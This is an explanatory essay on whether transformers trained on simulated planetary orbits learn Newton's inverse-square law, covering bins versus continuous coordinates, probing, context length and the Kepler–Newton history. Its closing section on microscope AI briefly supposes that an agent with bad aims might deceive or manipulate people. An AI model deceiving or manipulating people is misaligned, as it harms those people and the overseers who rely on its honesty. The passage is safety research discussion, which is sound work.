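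1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

The left side is the share of the coordinate's variation that the linear fit misses. Doubling the data divides this error by 2.2, while doubling the number of bins multiplies it by 2.5. With 10,000 training tokens, the formula gives an error of 0.008 for 128 bins and 0.13 for 1,024 bins.

The two exponents are similar, so the error depends mostly on how many training tokens there are per bin. That makes sense, because the network can place a bin only after it has appeared in enough sequences. But in the 2025 data, each bin appeared more than a million times on average. If one puts D = 2 × 10¹⁰ and V = 7,000 into the formula, it predicts

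0.52 × (2 × 10¹⁰)^(−1.15) × 7,000^(1.33) ≈ 10⁻⁷

The measured error is 0.14, more than a million times larger than the formula predicts. In terms of distance, the formula predicts that the map will be off by less than one bin, but the released network's map is off by about 750 bins.

This doesn't refute the formula within the range where the researchers fitted it, 64 to 1,024 bins and about 6,400 to 102,400 tokens. The 2025 run had about seven times as many bins as the largest of these experiments and 200,000 times as much data, and it used a different task and a much larger network. The researchers also recorded the best map that each small network reached at any point in training, whereas the released network is a snapshot from one point in training.

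The formula probably stops working because much of the improvement it measures may come from extra data reducing overfitting. With about 10,000 tokens, the small networks overfitted severely, fitting their training sequences much better than new ones, and their maps first improved and then got worse. Once the overfitting is gone, there is little reason for the map to keep improving at the same rate. Next-token training rewards the network for giving the right bin a high probability, and a network can do that without arranging its embeddings along a line.

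The researchers' own larger runs show such a slowdown. They repeated the sine-wave experiment with 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens, and the gains became much smaller at the upper end. The network with 7,000 bins still improved between one million and 100 million tokens, while one with 128 bins had almost stopped improving. The 2025 dataset is another 200 times larger. Nobody has measured the curve between those two dataset sizes, so it is unclear whether the map was still improving slowly when Vafa and colleagues stopped training or had stalled long before.

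### Wider networks and fewer bins

The Stanford researchers also varied the width of the embeddings, the number of values in each list. The map improved up to a width of about 8 and then hardly at all. With 7,000 bins, increasing the width from 32 to 768, the width of the 2025 network, made little difference and may have made the map slightly worse. An orbit has two coordinates rather than a sine wave's one, and the network may need to track other quantities too. The threshold for orbits could therefore be higher than 8, but it is unlikely to be near 768.

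These experiments give good evidence that wider embeddings would not have repaired the map, but no evidence about whether a deeper network would have predicted forces better. The small transformers all had two layers with one attention operation each, and the researchers did not vary the depth. Extra layers might not improve the embeddings, but they could help the network calculate distances from a distorted map.

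Cutting the number of bins from 7,000 to 128 had the largest effect, greatly improving the map for the same amount of data. But on the 2025 grid, 128 bins would each be 0.78 AU wide, so the Earth's whole orbit would span about three of them. The weekly bend in the Earth's path would shrink from about one bin to a fiftieth of a bin. Even for a planet at 5 AU recorded every six months, the bend would shrink from 27 bins to half a bin.

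The choice of grid is therefore a trade-off. Coarse bins make positions easy to learn but forces hard to detect, and fine bins do the opposite. In tests on simple orbits, the researchers found that an intermediate number of bins gave the best predictions, and that this number rose with the amount of training data. More data helps here because it lets the network use a finer grid, and the recorded positions show signs of the force only if the grid is fine enough.

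### Coordinates without bins

A network can avoid the trade-off by taking x and y as numbers and predicting two numbers, with the squared distance between the predicted and true positions as the penalty. It doesn't need to learn a map of positions, because its input already contains the coordinates.

The Stanford researchers suggest that Vafa and colleagues got better results with bins because of how errors build up. A network receives the true past positions in training, but has to rely on its own predictions when it generates an orbit. If one predicted position is off by 0.01 and the position before it was right, the two imply a slightly wrong velocity. If the planet moved in a straight line, the error would then reach 0.5 after fifty steps. The network's inputs also become unlike any in its training data, which can make its later predictions much worse. When the researchers generated orbits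 this way, the errors started small but grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.

Binning limits prediction errors in two ways that a continuous output does not. Rounding a prediction to the nearest bin removes any error too small to change the bin, and no prediction can leave the grid.

The remedy comes from image generation. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Next-Token*, trained a network that produces an image piece by piece. They mixed random noise into the earlier pieces during training, with a different amount for each piece, so that the network learned to continue from an imperfect start. The Stanford researchers did the same with orbits. They added a random error to every past position and left the target, the true next position, unchanged:

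penalty = | true next position − prediction from (past positions + σ × random noise) |²

Here σ sets the size of the noise. Of the values shown, 0.1 gave the best orbits. With less noise, errors still built up, and with more, the noise obscured the motion the network was supposed to learn.

They then compared the two approaches on simulated ellipses with semi-major axes between 0.5 and 2, in units where GM is 1. Each network received 50 positions, generated the next 50, and was scored by its average distance from the true path. For each amount of training data, they chose the best number of bins for the networks with bins and the best noise level for those with continuous coordinates. The networks with continuous coordinates were more accurate at every data size and needed less data to avoid overfitting. With 100,000 tokens, the networks with bins still did noticeably worse on new orbits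 than on their training orbits, while those with continuous coordinates did about equally well on both.

Without noise, the result could reverse. At large data sizes, networks with continuous coordinates did worse than the best networks with bins, and Vafa and colleagues used far more data than that. They don't mention adding noise, so both findings are probably right for the networks each group trained.

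The comparison may not apply to the full 2025 problem, though. The Stanford researchers' orbits differ in size by a factor of four, compared with 140 in the 2025 data, and all have the same star mass and time step. Over the wider range, a squared-error penalty depends mostly on the outer planets, because a small relative error there is a large distance. A network could reduce the penalty while still predicting the inner planets' positions badly, even though the star's gravity is strongest there.

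The noise may also make the force harder to learn. In this dataset, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves about 0.2 between recorded positions, and gravity bends its path by 0.04. The Newtonian formula magnifies noise in the two latest positions, as it does rounding errors. With noise of 0.1 in each coordinate, its prediction would be off by about 0.22, more than the planet moves in one step. With this much noise, a method that averages over many past positions, such as fitting an ellipse, would predict better. Even with continuous coordinates, the researchers could read the force precisely from a network's activations only when they cut its context length to two positions.

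### Runs at other scales

The best test would be to repeat the 2025 force experiment on networks of several sizes, each trained on several amounts of data. No one appears to have published this test. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* comes closest. It trained transformers of almost the same size as the 2025 model (108.5 million parameters), with the same number of bins, but on only 100,000 orbits, a hundredth of the 2025 training set, and with about five passes through the data instead of 25.

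After fine-tuning on 25 force labels per orbit, the standard version's predicted forces had an average cosine of 0.337 with the true forces, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. That is a poor result, from a network with far less training than Vafa and colleagues' network. But they didn't report a matching number, so the two runs can't show how the result changes with training. The paper itself notes that claims about data efficiency would need matched learning curves.

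Other results in the paper give indirect evidence about scale. A larger network should predict positions better, but better position predictions didn't reliably bring better forces. One variant has an added component that works with the distances and relative motions of the bodies. It had the lowest forecast error of the nine variants fine-tuned on forces, 0.063 AU² compared with 0.203 AU² for an otherwise matching network. But its force arrows had an average cosine of only 0.246, compared with 0.373 for the matching network. A different variant reached 0.544 with the same amount of data. It predicts each planet's movement relative to the star, and an extra training penalty trains it to predict how its own activations for a planet will change by the next observation. The force results come from a single pre-training run per variant, so the ranking could change with more runs.

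Chance differences between training runs are large enough to hide the effect of network size. The researchers trained the standard network five times on the same data, changing only the random start, and its forecast errors ranged from 0.08 to 2.97 AU², a factor of 36. Anyone who trained only one network at each size could easily mistake this variation for a trend.

Video models are a looser comparison. *Principia* (2026) scores generated videos on how well they follow particular physical laws. Nvidia's Cosmos model improved on friction (+0.29) and pendulums (+0.24) between 2 and 14 billion parameters but got worse on restitution, the speed an object keeps when it bounces (−0.09). The Wan2.2 model improved on friction, inertia and pendulums between 5 and 14 billion parameters and got slightly worse on momentum (−0.05). These results show that a larger model can improve on one physical law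 and not on another, but they are weak evidence about forces on planets, because the models learn from real footage and the scores measure how videos look.

### What scale could not have changed

More data or a larger model would not have removed some of the obstacles in the 2025 experiment. However many orbits it saw, the model could not have determined a light planet's mass or distinguished between two laws that produce the same motion, as in Yuan and Liu's example of the circle.

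The transformer's one-step error in the main results was already near the limit set by rounding, so a larger network or a longer run could have reduced it only slightly. Next-position training would then have done little more to make the network reorganise its embeddings or compute a force. A larger network or a longer run could still have improved predictions at long range, where the errors were much larger, and might have reduced the number of force labels needed in fine-tuning. Unlike more of the same training, a finer grid, continuous coordinates or a different training objective would have changed what the network was rewarded for learning.

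## What does a transformer compute in order to predict an orbit?

A network that receives coordinates as plain numbers doesn't need to learn a map of space, but it still has to compute the next position from past ones. It could estimate the ellipse and continue along it, or it could compute the star's pull and use that to step forward. The second half of *From Kepler to Newton* looks for signs of both methods inside transformers trained on continuous coordinates. The results depend on how many past positions the network receives.

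### Two positions or a hundred

The researchers simulated the same kind of ellipses as in their comparison with bins, with eccentricities spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. Each orbit has 100 positions, one every 0.2 time units, in units where GM is 1. They varied the context length between 2 and 100 positions, then fitted linear probes to the activations at many points in each network. For each quantity, they report the R² from the point where the probe worked best.

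On the Newtonian side they probed for the size of the force and its x and y components. On the Keplerian side they probed for half the longest diameter of the ellipse, half the shortest, and the two components of the Laplace-Runge-Lenz vector. This vector is an arrow that stays the same throughout an orbit under an inverse-square force. For a planet at (x, y), at distance r from the star and with velocity (v_x, v_y), let L = x v_y − y v_x be its angular momentum per unit of mass. The components are then

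A_x = v_y L − GM x / r

A_y = −v_x L − GM y / r

The vector points from the star towards the planet's closest approach, and its length is GM times the eccentricity. For example, suppose GM is 1 and the orbit has a semi-major axis of 1 and an eccentricity of 0.5. At its closest, the planet is at (0.5, 0) with velocity (0, 1.732), so L is 0.866 and the vector is (1.5 − 1, 0) = (0.5, 0). At its farthest, the planet is at (−1.5, 0) with velocity (0, −0.577), so L is again 0.866 and the vector is (−0.5 + 1, 0) = (0.5, 0). When GM is 1, the vector's components are also the constants A and B in the ellipse equation d = p − Ax − By, which the Keplerian solution fits to the recorded positions. The components and the semi-major axis together give the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse.

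The two extreme context lengths gave opposite results:

| Context length | Force, R² | Ellipse parameters, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Newton's law is a second-order equation, so if GM is known, the current position and velocity determine the rest of the path. The researchers chose a context of two because two positions a short time apart give both.

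An R² of 0.9 is a poor result for these quantities. The semi-major axes in the data have a standard deviation of 0.43, so an R² of 0.9 means a typical error of about 0.14, enough to change the period of an average orbit by about 16%. The force varies far more, from about 0.08 at the greatest distance in the data to 100 at the smallest, with a standard deviation of about 2. An R² of 0.9 for the force means a typical error of about 0.65, more than twice the force at a distance of 2, which is 0.25. Even an R² of 0.999 means a typical error of about 0.065. The largest errors may well fall on the few close passes, but R² doesn't measure where errors fall.

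The paper's appendix, which covers intermediate context lengths, describes networks becoming gradually more Keplerian and less Newtonian as the context grows. (The caption under the appendix plots swaps the two labels.) Both kinds of quantity are partly readable at both extremes of context length, so the networks differ in degree. The paper nevertheless calls the change from one solution to the other a phase transition, and Liu calls it sharp.

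### Why the longer context predicts better

The networks with longer contexts made smaller errors when they generated orbits. The researchers attributed this to the ellipse method's better handling of noise.

When the network has only two positions to work from, an error in one also gives a wrong velocity. The position error then grows faster on an orbit than on a straight line, because the wrong velocity also changes the period. If the network places a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 at a point 0.001 too far along the path, the planet will be about 0.15 from its correct position fifty steps later, three times the error in straight-line motion.

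The test may have favoured long contexts. If the researchers again supplied 50 true positions and had each network generate 50 more, a network with a context of 100 could still use all the true positions at its last step, while a network with a context of two had only its own predictions to work from after the second step.

Better predictions from a longer context therefore don't show that the network fits ellipses. A program that precisely estimates the current velocity from all the past positions, then steps forward with Newton's law, would also beat a program that has only two positions.

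In these experiments, choosing the network with the lowest prediction error means choosing one with a long context, and its activations show the force least clearly. Liu considers a hard limit on context undesirable because some models, such as those that generate video, have to stay consistent over long stretches. Liu suggests making only some of a transformer's attention operations local, so that the others can still use the distant past, but the paper does not test such a network.

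One can also reward the network for representing the force, in the hope that it will still forecast well. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* tried this with its orbit transformers, which use bins and a long context. It added an output that had to predict a physical quantity from the activations during pre-training, and removed this output before testing. Across three training runs, the average forecast error was 1.08 AU² for the plain network, 4.88 AU² with force as the additional target, and 0.14 AU² with angular momentum. Angular momentum stays constant along an orbit and expresses Kepler's equal-area law, so the network forecast better with a Keplerian target than with a Newtonian one.

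The runs varied too much to conclude that the force target did harm. In a larger set of five runs, the network trained with an angular momentum target did better than the plain network every time. But in only three of them did it do better than a network trained with a made-up target that isn't constant along the orbit, so the constancy of angular momentum may not be why it helped. Pre-training with forces didn't help the network predict them later. After the researchers fine-tuned each network on a few force labels, the average cosine between predicted and true force directions was 0.28 for the network pre-trained with forces and 0.34 for the plain one, from a single run of each.

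### Does a short context make the network Newtonian?

The probes support a narrower claim than the conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* makes. Its lay summary says that a network trained with the right assumptions "begins to infer the underlying gravitational forces", and its abstract says that without such assumptions the correct model is "impossible to learn".

Every orbit in the data has the same GM, and the planet's mass plays no part, so the force depends only on the planet's current position. The appendix lists the size of the force and 1/r² as separate targets for the probes, but in these units they are the same number. A network that represents this number has a particular function of distance, but the experiment cannot show whether it would change the force correctly for a heavier star, because the data include none.

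The recipe doesn't carry over directly to the 2025 data, where a network needs a third position because the star's mass varies. With ten interleaved planets, three positions of the same planet span 21 entries of context. The half-year intervals are also too long for a single Newtonian step when a planet is close to the star. The Stanford researchers list their use of only one time interval as a limitation.

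A probe can also find a force that the network never computed to make its prediction. Acceleration is roughly the second difference of three successive positions divided by the square of the time step, which is a weighted sum of those positions. In a network that outputs coordinates as numbers, the predicted next position is normally a weighted sum of the last activations. If the two latest input positions can also be read linearly from those activations, a linear probe can recover the approximate acceleration from any accurate predictor, whatever its method.

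This shortcut cannot explain the whole result, because the interval of 0.2 is too long for the most stretched orbits. When the semi-major axis and eccentricity are both 0.5, the weighted sum gives 11.1 at the closest approach, where the true acceleration is 16. Errors of this size would keep the R² well below 0.999. But the shortcut could contribute to a rough score such as 0.9, so the network with a context of 100 may not represent force in any meaningful sense.

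The score of 0.999 may not be a result of training. Each of a network's many internal activations is a nonlinear function of its inputs, and a context of two gives the network only four input numbers. A weighted sum of hundreds of such functions can approximate many smooth functions of position, including x/r³, even in an untrained network. Running the same probe on an untrained network would test this. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), which tests whether transformers represent the hidden states of simple random processes, includes such a comparison, but *From Kepler to Newton* doesn't report one for the force.

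The Keplerian result has its own weakness, because the researchers started every simulated planet at its closest approach to the star. The first position in a sequence therefore lies exactly in the direction of the Laplace-Runge-Lenz vector, and its distance from the star is a(1 − e). An entry's place in the sequence also gives the time since the closest approach, which is t in Kepler's equation. A network with a context of 100 always has that first position, while a network with a context of two loses it after the second step. The long-context network could thus get the orientation of the ellipse from that one point without fitting a curve. Starting each planet at a random point on its orbit would remove this advantage, and the ellipse parameters might then be harder to read.

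### Readable or used?

Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe finds. Researchers usually test this with activation patching, in which they run the network on one input, replace part of its activations with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as expected. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes the standard method as using a probe to find a representation, then intervening to show that the network depends on it. Its example is earlier work on the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, where probes found the best move several turns ahead in the network's activations, and patching showed that the network needed this information in some positions.

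*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) applied the recipe to transformers trained on sequences from interacting agents. Probes could read an estimate of each agent's hidden state. The researchers treat this as only correlational evidence. They then inserted the estimate from a different sequence, and the altered network predicted that sequence's next token almost as well as an unaltered network predicts the next token of its own sequence.

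The same test would be simple to design for orbits. For a planet at distance 1, where the acceleration is 1, one would change only the part of the activations that encodes the force, setting it to the value for distance 2, which is 0.25. If the network uses the force as Newton's formula does, its predicted next position should move away from the star by 0.2² × 0.75 = 0.03, where 0.2 is the time step. If the prediction doesn't move, the force can be read from the activations but the network doesn't use it. One could edit the Laplace-Runge-Lenz vector in the long-context network in the same way and check whether the prediction moves onto the new ellipse.

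*From Kepler to Newton* and its appendix contain no such intervention. The researchers also didn't repeat Vafa and colleagues' force test on their short-context network, by fine-tuning it on a few forces and checking whether it extrapolates with the inverse-square law. That would have been the most direct reply to the 2025 result, which is a claim about how a network learns a new task. The Stanford researchers acknowledge that their probes reveal only implicit knowledge, and that a probe finds only what the researcher already thought to look for.

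Later results are mixed on how well the force can be read from a network. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* fitted linear probes for acceleration to four of its networks without changing them. The errors were between 98.7% and 99.4% of the error from always predicting zero, and the predicted directions had an average cosine of about 0.2 with the true ones. By contrast, Internò and colleagues read fairly accurate forces from a frozen network, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the correct model is impossible to learn without the added assumptions.

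The difference is probably due largely to the data. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, the two bodies together have about a hundredth of the sun's mass, so they barely accelerate. At a separation of 1 AU, with weekly steps, the path bends by about a hundredth of a bin. A network can predict such data well while almost ignoring gravity, at least over short stretches. The training runs were also fairly small and used long contexts, so they don't test the claim about short ones. No published study appears to have repeated the context-length experiment with varying star masses.

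### Ellipses or rules of thumb?

Vafa and colleagues suggest that their own network instead relies on "piecemeal heuristics rather than a compact world model", meaning a collection of rules of thumb that each work for some inputs or some tasks. They cite studies that found similar collections inside transformers trained on Othello and on arithmetic.

A transformer could predict orbits well using simple rules that don't involve an ellipse, a force or a mass. Over weekly steps, most planets move in almost a straight line, so the network can repeat the last displacement and occasionally correct it by one bin. For planets far from the star, adding a small bend towards the star is enough even over six-month steps. If a planet has already gone round several times, the network can find when it was last in nearly the same place and copy what came next. Attention is well suited to this lookup, and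 there is often something to copy, since a sequence of six-month steps can cover more than eight orbits of a planet at 21 AU. The network could switch between these rules depending on the time interval and the planet's distance from the star.

There is little direct evidence that the 2025 network uses rules of thumb. Vafa and colleagues base the claim largely on the five different formulas from the symbolic regression, but these probably reflect an unstable search. The poor result on the inductive bias probe is consistent with rules of thumb, but also with an ellipse-based method, because the probe only compared the network with Newton's variables.

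The evidence that the 2025 network fits ellipses is no better. Liu writes that the transformer of Vafa and colleagues is learning Kepler's laws, but admits to skipping over the details of tokenisation. The Stanford researchers found the ellipse parameters in their own networks, which used continuous coordinates, one star mass and one time interval. In the released 2025 network they examined only the embeddings of the bins, and did not look for the semi-major axis or the Laplace-Runge-Lenz vector. That network's data are also much more varied, which leaves more room for special cases.

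The methods also make different predictions for unusual paths. If a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 suddenly sped up by 10%, its new orbit would have a semi-major axis of 1.27 and a period 42% longer. A network that steps forward from the two latest positions would be right again as soon as both came after the change. One that fits a single ellipse to all past positions would make errors for some time, because those positions would come from two different orbits. One that copies from the previous lap would keep predicting the old orbit. *From Kepler to Newton* speculates that a Newtonian network would generalise far beyond its training data and an ellipse-fitting one would not, but doesn't test either on such a case.

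Each explanation could hold at a different stage. The ellipse's semi-major axis a and period T give GM = 4π²a³/T², and dividing GM by the square of the planet's distance r from the star gives its acceleration. But a network that stores a and T to predict positions has never had to combine them in this way. When researchers fine-tune it on a few force labels, it has to learn the combination from those labels alone, and many simpler functions will fit them. The network's force predictions could then look like a set of unrelated rules of thumb, even if it had used one consistent method to predict the orbits.

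## Is the comparison with Kepler and Newton a fair one?

Vafa and colleagues use the step from Kepler's predictions to Newton's laws to explain what they hope a foundation model will do. They add a parallel from biology, where animal breeders noticed patterns in the traits of offspring long before Gregor Mendel had a theory of inheritance.

Vafa (2025) concedes that Newton "didn't add much" for anyone who cares only about orbits, since his laws give the same predictions as Kepler's. Their advantage is that they also explain pendulums, cannonballs and rockets. The concession is right for the simulated solar systems, where the planets don't pull on one another and every path is a perfect ellipse, but not for the real one. Soon after finishing a first short tract on orbits in 1684, Newton concluded that the planets never move in exact ellipses or follow the same path twice, because they all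 pull on one another. Astronomers later used his theory to calculate these departures from Kepler's laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, this success ended all opposition to the theory.

### Was Kepler only a predictor?

Kepler tried to explain why the planets follow their orbits, though Vafa and colleagues write that his model couldn't. The title of his 1609 book, which contains his first two laws, begins *New Astronomy Based upon Causes or Celestial Physics*, and Gingerich (2019) considers bringing physics into astronomy Kepler's most fundamental contribution.

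In Kepler's physics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johannes Kepler* (2011) describes it, the rotating sun sends out a power, probably magnetic, that sweeps the planets round and weakens with distance. The planets lag behind the sun's rotation because matter tends towards rest. Each planet is also a magnet, and the sun attracts one of its poles and repels the other, which moves the planet closer and then farther away. Almost all of this is wrong, since a planet needs no push to keep moving and the force on it points towards the sun, not along its path. But the search for causes helped Kepler, who found the law of equal areas first and then reached the ellipse while working out the supposed force's effects. McMullin (1998), in *Kepler, Johannes (1571–1630)*, credits Kepler with the idea of a force between sun and planet that depends on distance, which pointed the way for Newton.

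Newton declined to say what causes gravity. A French review of the *Principia* complained that he had written as a geometer and had yet to provide a physics. If explaining orbits means naming their cause, Kepler tried harder to do it than Newton did. Vafa drew a more defensible contrast when he told MIT that Newton's ideas generalised to new tasks.

Kepler also once rejected a model that predicted well. Before the ellipse, he fitted the orbit of Mars with an off-centre circle, using twelve observations from nights when the sun, the Earth and Mars were in line. The circle gave the planet's direction to within 2 arcminutes (the full moon is about 31 arcminutes wide). Kepler then checked it against the planet's latitude, its angle above or below the plane of the Earth's orbit, and found a discrepancy of 8 arcminutes. Tycho's observations were too accurate to explain an error that large, so Kepler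 rejected the circle. He later wrote that those eight minutes had led to "the reformation of all of astronomy". Vafa and colleagues' force test works in much the same way, because a model can fit one quantity well and still fail on another that depends on the same orbit.

Kepler found three short laws that hold for every planet. The transformer outputs a list of positions, and any general rule behind them is spread over 109 million parameters.

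### How Newton reached the inverse square

Kepler's laws were not yet settled when Newton set out to explain them. By 1680 Newton knew of seven ways to calculate planetary orbits, all about equally accurate, and only two of them used the law of equal areas. The calculated positions were sometimes off by a quarter of the moon's width, though Vafa and colleagues describe Kepler's predictions as near-perfect. Astronomers used ellipses because they worked, but for every planet except Mercury and Mars, they could not have told an ellipse from an off-centre circle.

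Newton's argument for the inverse-square law started from Kepler's third law. In 1673 Christiaan Huygens had published a formula for the force that keeps a body moving steadily in a circle. The force is proportional to r/T², where r is the radius and T is the period. By Kepler's third law, T² is proportional to r³, so the force on the planets is proportional to r/r³, or 1/r². For Jupiter, with r in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun and T in years, r/T² is 5.202/11.86² and 1/r² is 1/5.202², and both are about 0.0370.

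This is only approximate, because real orbits aren't circles. The elliptical shape was little help. In a nearly circular ellipse the foci lie close to the centre, so a spring-like force would produce almost the same path. Newton relied instead on the fact that a planet's farthest point from the sun stays in the same direction from one orbit to the next. For a nearly circular orbit under a force proportional to rⁿ, with an angle of θ degrees between the farthest and nearest points, Newton proved that

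n = (180/θ)² − 3

Suppose the sun's pull varies as distance to the power n, and let θ be the angle a planet travels around the sun between its closest and farthest points. If θ is exactly 180 degrees, then n is −2. If n were −2.001, θ would be 180.09 degrees and the whole orbit would turn by 0.18 degrees each time round. After 20 orbits of Mars, or about 38 years, it would have turned by 3.6 degrees, about seven times the apparent width of the moon.

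The transformer's training data contain both kinds of evidence, so Newton had no better evidence than the network about how a planet's acceleration depends on distance.

### The Moon test

Planetary orbits cannot show that the force on the planets is the same thing as weight on Earth. For that, Newton compared the Moon with a falling stone. The calculation in Book III of Newton's *Principia* takes the Moon's distance as 60 Earth radii, its period as 27 days, 7 hours and 43 minutes, and the Earth's circumference as 123,249,600 Paris feet. A Paris foot was about 32.5 centimetres. In modern form, the steps are:

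1. The Moon's orbit is 60 times as long as the Earth's circumference, or 7.395 billion feet, so the Moon travels about 187,960 feet in a minute.
2. In that minute it falls away from a straight line by the square of this distance divided by the diameter of the orbit, which is 15.01 feet.
3. Newton raises the figure by about one part in 178, to 15.09 feet, because the sun's pull slightly loosens the Earth's hold on the Moon.
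4. If the force follows the inverse square, it is 60 × 60 = 3,600 times stronger at the Earth's surface. The distance fallen grows with the square of the time, so a fall of one second is 3,600 times shorter than a fall of one minute. The two factors cancel, and a stone should fall 15.09 feet in its first second.
5. Huygens had found that a pendulum that swings once a second in Paris is 3.059 feet long. Half that length times π² gives the distance a body falls in one second, which is 15.10 feet.

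Newton added that if gravity were separate from the force that holds the Moon in orbit, both forces would act on a falling stone. The stone would then fall about 30 feet in the first second, farther than it actually does.

The match is close partly because of the inputs Newton chose. He lists estimates of the Moon's distance from 59 to 60½ Earth radii, after correcting a lower one by Tycho. The predicted fall grows with the cube of that distance, so it could have been anywhere from 14.4 to 15.5 feet. His correction for the sun is also twice the value he gives later in the same book. The test therefore shows agreement to within about 5%. That is still strong evidence for an inverse-square law, because a 1/r force would give a fall of 0.25 feet and a 1/r³ force would give 906 feet.

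Step 4 also assumes that the Earth pulls on a stone at its surface as if all the Earth's mass were at its centre. Newton had to prove this for a sphere, as *Constructive Euclidean Proofs of the Equivalence Between Keplerian Orbits and Newton's Inverse-Square* points out in its account of the Moon comparison.

### What other evidence did Newton have?

Comets gave some of the best support for Newton's law. They cross the space between the planets' orbits, often at steep angles, and Newton's method for calculating their paths assumed an inverse-square pull towards the sun all the way. For the comet of 1723, the calculated positions were all within 1 arcminute of the observed ones. The tides are a famous example but were weaker evidence. Newton correctly named the pull of the sun and Moon as their cause but ignored the Earth's rotation, and Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a proper theory only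 in the 1770s. The Earth's flattened shape and the change in gravity with latitude were the only results in the *Principia* that required every particle of matter to attract, and not just whole planets and stars.

Pendulums and cannonballs belong on this list too. Galileo had a law for projectiles and Huygens had one for pendulums, and Newton showed that both were special cases of universal gravity. Pendulums were evidence for universal gravity before it was applied to them, because the Moon test depends on Huygens's pendulum.

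The transformer received only the positions of planets. That could explain failures on cannonballs or tides, but the researchers tested it only on forces on planets like those in its training data.

The planets' masses are a better excuse for the network's failure. Newton could work out a body's mass from the orbits of its satellites, which gave him values for the sun, the Earth, Jupiter and Saturn, but not for Mercury, Venus or Mars. The Moon has no satellite, so he estimated the strength of its pull from the tides and got more than twice the correct value. He could calculate how fast Mars accelerates towards the sun, but not the force on it, which is the quantity the network had to predict in the 2025 experiment on force sizes. To make up for the missing masses, the experiment gave the network two labelled forces from each test orbit.

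### Three meanings of "Kepler-level"

A transformer could match Kepler by predicting positions as accurately as he did, by representing the size and shape of the ellipse in its activations, or by providing general laws that people can read. The evidence differs for each.

The evidence supports the comparison on accuracy of positions. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008), astronomers' models typically erred by several degrees before Kepler, whose system was nearly 100 times more accurate. The transformer's published error 100 steps ahead is about 0.31 AU in each coordinate, if the researchers divided positions by 50 AU. For a planet 21 AU from its star, that is about 50 arcminutes as seen from the star. The second published set of results, for six-month intervals, gives an error of only 5 arcminutes. Kepler's positions could be off by more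 than that, up to a quarter of the moon's width. The comparison is rough, since Kepler had to predict directions as seen from a moving Earth, and a few badly predicted orbits may account for most of the transformer's average error.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, probes accurately read ellipse parameters from small transformers with long contexts, and the paper calls its networks Keplerian in this sense. Nobody has reported looking for these parameters in the 2025 network, which is a different network.

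There is no evidence that the transformer has produced an explicit law, as Kepler did. The probes found quantities that the researchers had chosen in advance, and none of them was the period, which Kepler's third law relates to the size of the orbit. In the 2025 data, where the star's mass varies, a network could use the third law to work out the star's mass from one planet's period and distance, and therefore how fast the star's other planets move. Nobody appears to have checked whether the transformer does this. Even if it does, the law would still be implicit in the network's parameters, whereas Kepler wrote his down, so Newton could combine it with Huygens's formula in a line of algebra.

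### Where the comparison holds

The transformer trained on about 55 million orbits, while Kepler worked with six planets and one star. Kepler also had to work out the Earth's own path before the other planets' positions made sense, but the transformer's coordinates were already centred on the star. The transformer's ellipses were easier to recognise too. Mars's orbit is only 0.4% narrower than it is long, which would shift the orbit's edge by less than half a bin on the transformer's grid, compared with about 36 bins for a simulated planet at 21 AU with the average eccentricity of 0.22. The grid was coarse for planets near their stars, since one bin at Mars's distance covers about 32 arcminutes, four times the discrepancy that made Kepler give up the circle. But a learner with hundreds of positions per system can average out much of that error.

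The oracle's success also supports the comparison, because it shows that the force task can be learned from the right variables. But the oracle was given those variables, and choosing them was a large part of Newton's achievement. The *Principia* opens by defining mass and centripetal force, a term Newton coined, and explaining how to measure them.

The experiment with force arrows for the eight planets is the closest match to the history, because it mostly tested the direction of the force, which Newton derived from Kepler's second law. The transformer's arrows were wrong. Internò and colleagues argue that fine-tuning damaged what the network had learned. If it did not, the network had not reached this first step from Kepler's laws to Newton's.

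## What does the result imply for learning science from trained predictors?

People already know the law of gravity, so planetary orbits are a useful test case for subjects where nobody knows the underlying law. Researchers now train predictors on protein structures, gene activity and weather records, and some hope to learn from the trained networks how these systems work.

### Microscope AI

The most explicit version of this hope is microscope AI, a proposal from AI safety research. Researchers would train a network to predict some body of data, study its internals with interpretability tools (methods for working out what a network computes), and use what they find to improve human decisions. The network itself would never act in the world. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) presents the idea as Hubinger's personal reading of the views of Olah, an interpretability researcher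 then at OpenAI. Olah credited Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen with much of the idea and Nick Cammarata with the name.

The main attraction of learning science from trained predictors is safety. An agent chooses its outputs for their effects, so an agent with bad aims might deceive or manipulate people. A network that only predicts data doesn't model the effects of its outputs, so it lacks the usual means of manipulation.

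Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, judges microscope AI and ten other proposals by four criteria: whether the training objective is the right one (outer alignment), whether the trained network actually pursues it (inner alignment), whether the training is affordable compared with the alternatives, and whether the finished system is useful enough to compete with them. The orbit case bears mainly on usefulness, because microscope AI fails if the network holds no general knowledge or if nobody can extract it.

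### What the orbit case puts in doubt

Microscope AI assumes a network that predicts well has learned something general about its subject. Vafa and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Their transformer's one-step predictions were close to the limit set by rounding, but its later force predictions showed no trace of the inverse-square law. Anyone who had trained the same network on an unfamiliar system would have seen the same excellent score and had no warning that it had missed the underlying law.

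They fine-tuned the network and studied its answers, so their experiment does not show that its internals contain nothing useful. They give two reasons for not analysing the internals: large networks are hard to interpret, and what one finds may not match how the network behaves on new data. These are good reasons if the question is how well a network will work as a tool for new tasks. Someone who studies the internals to learn science doesn't need the network itself to apply its knowledge to new tasks, because a person will do that.

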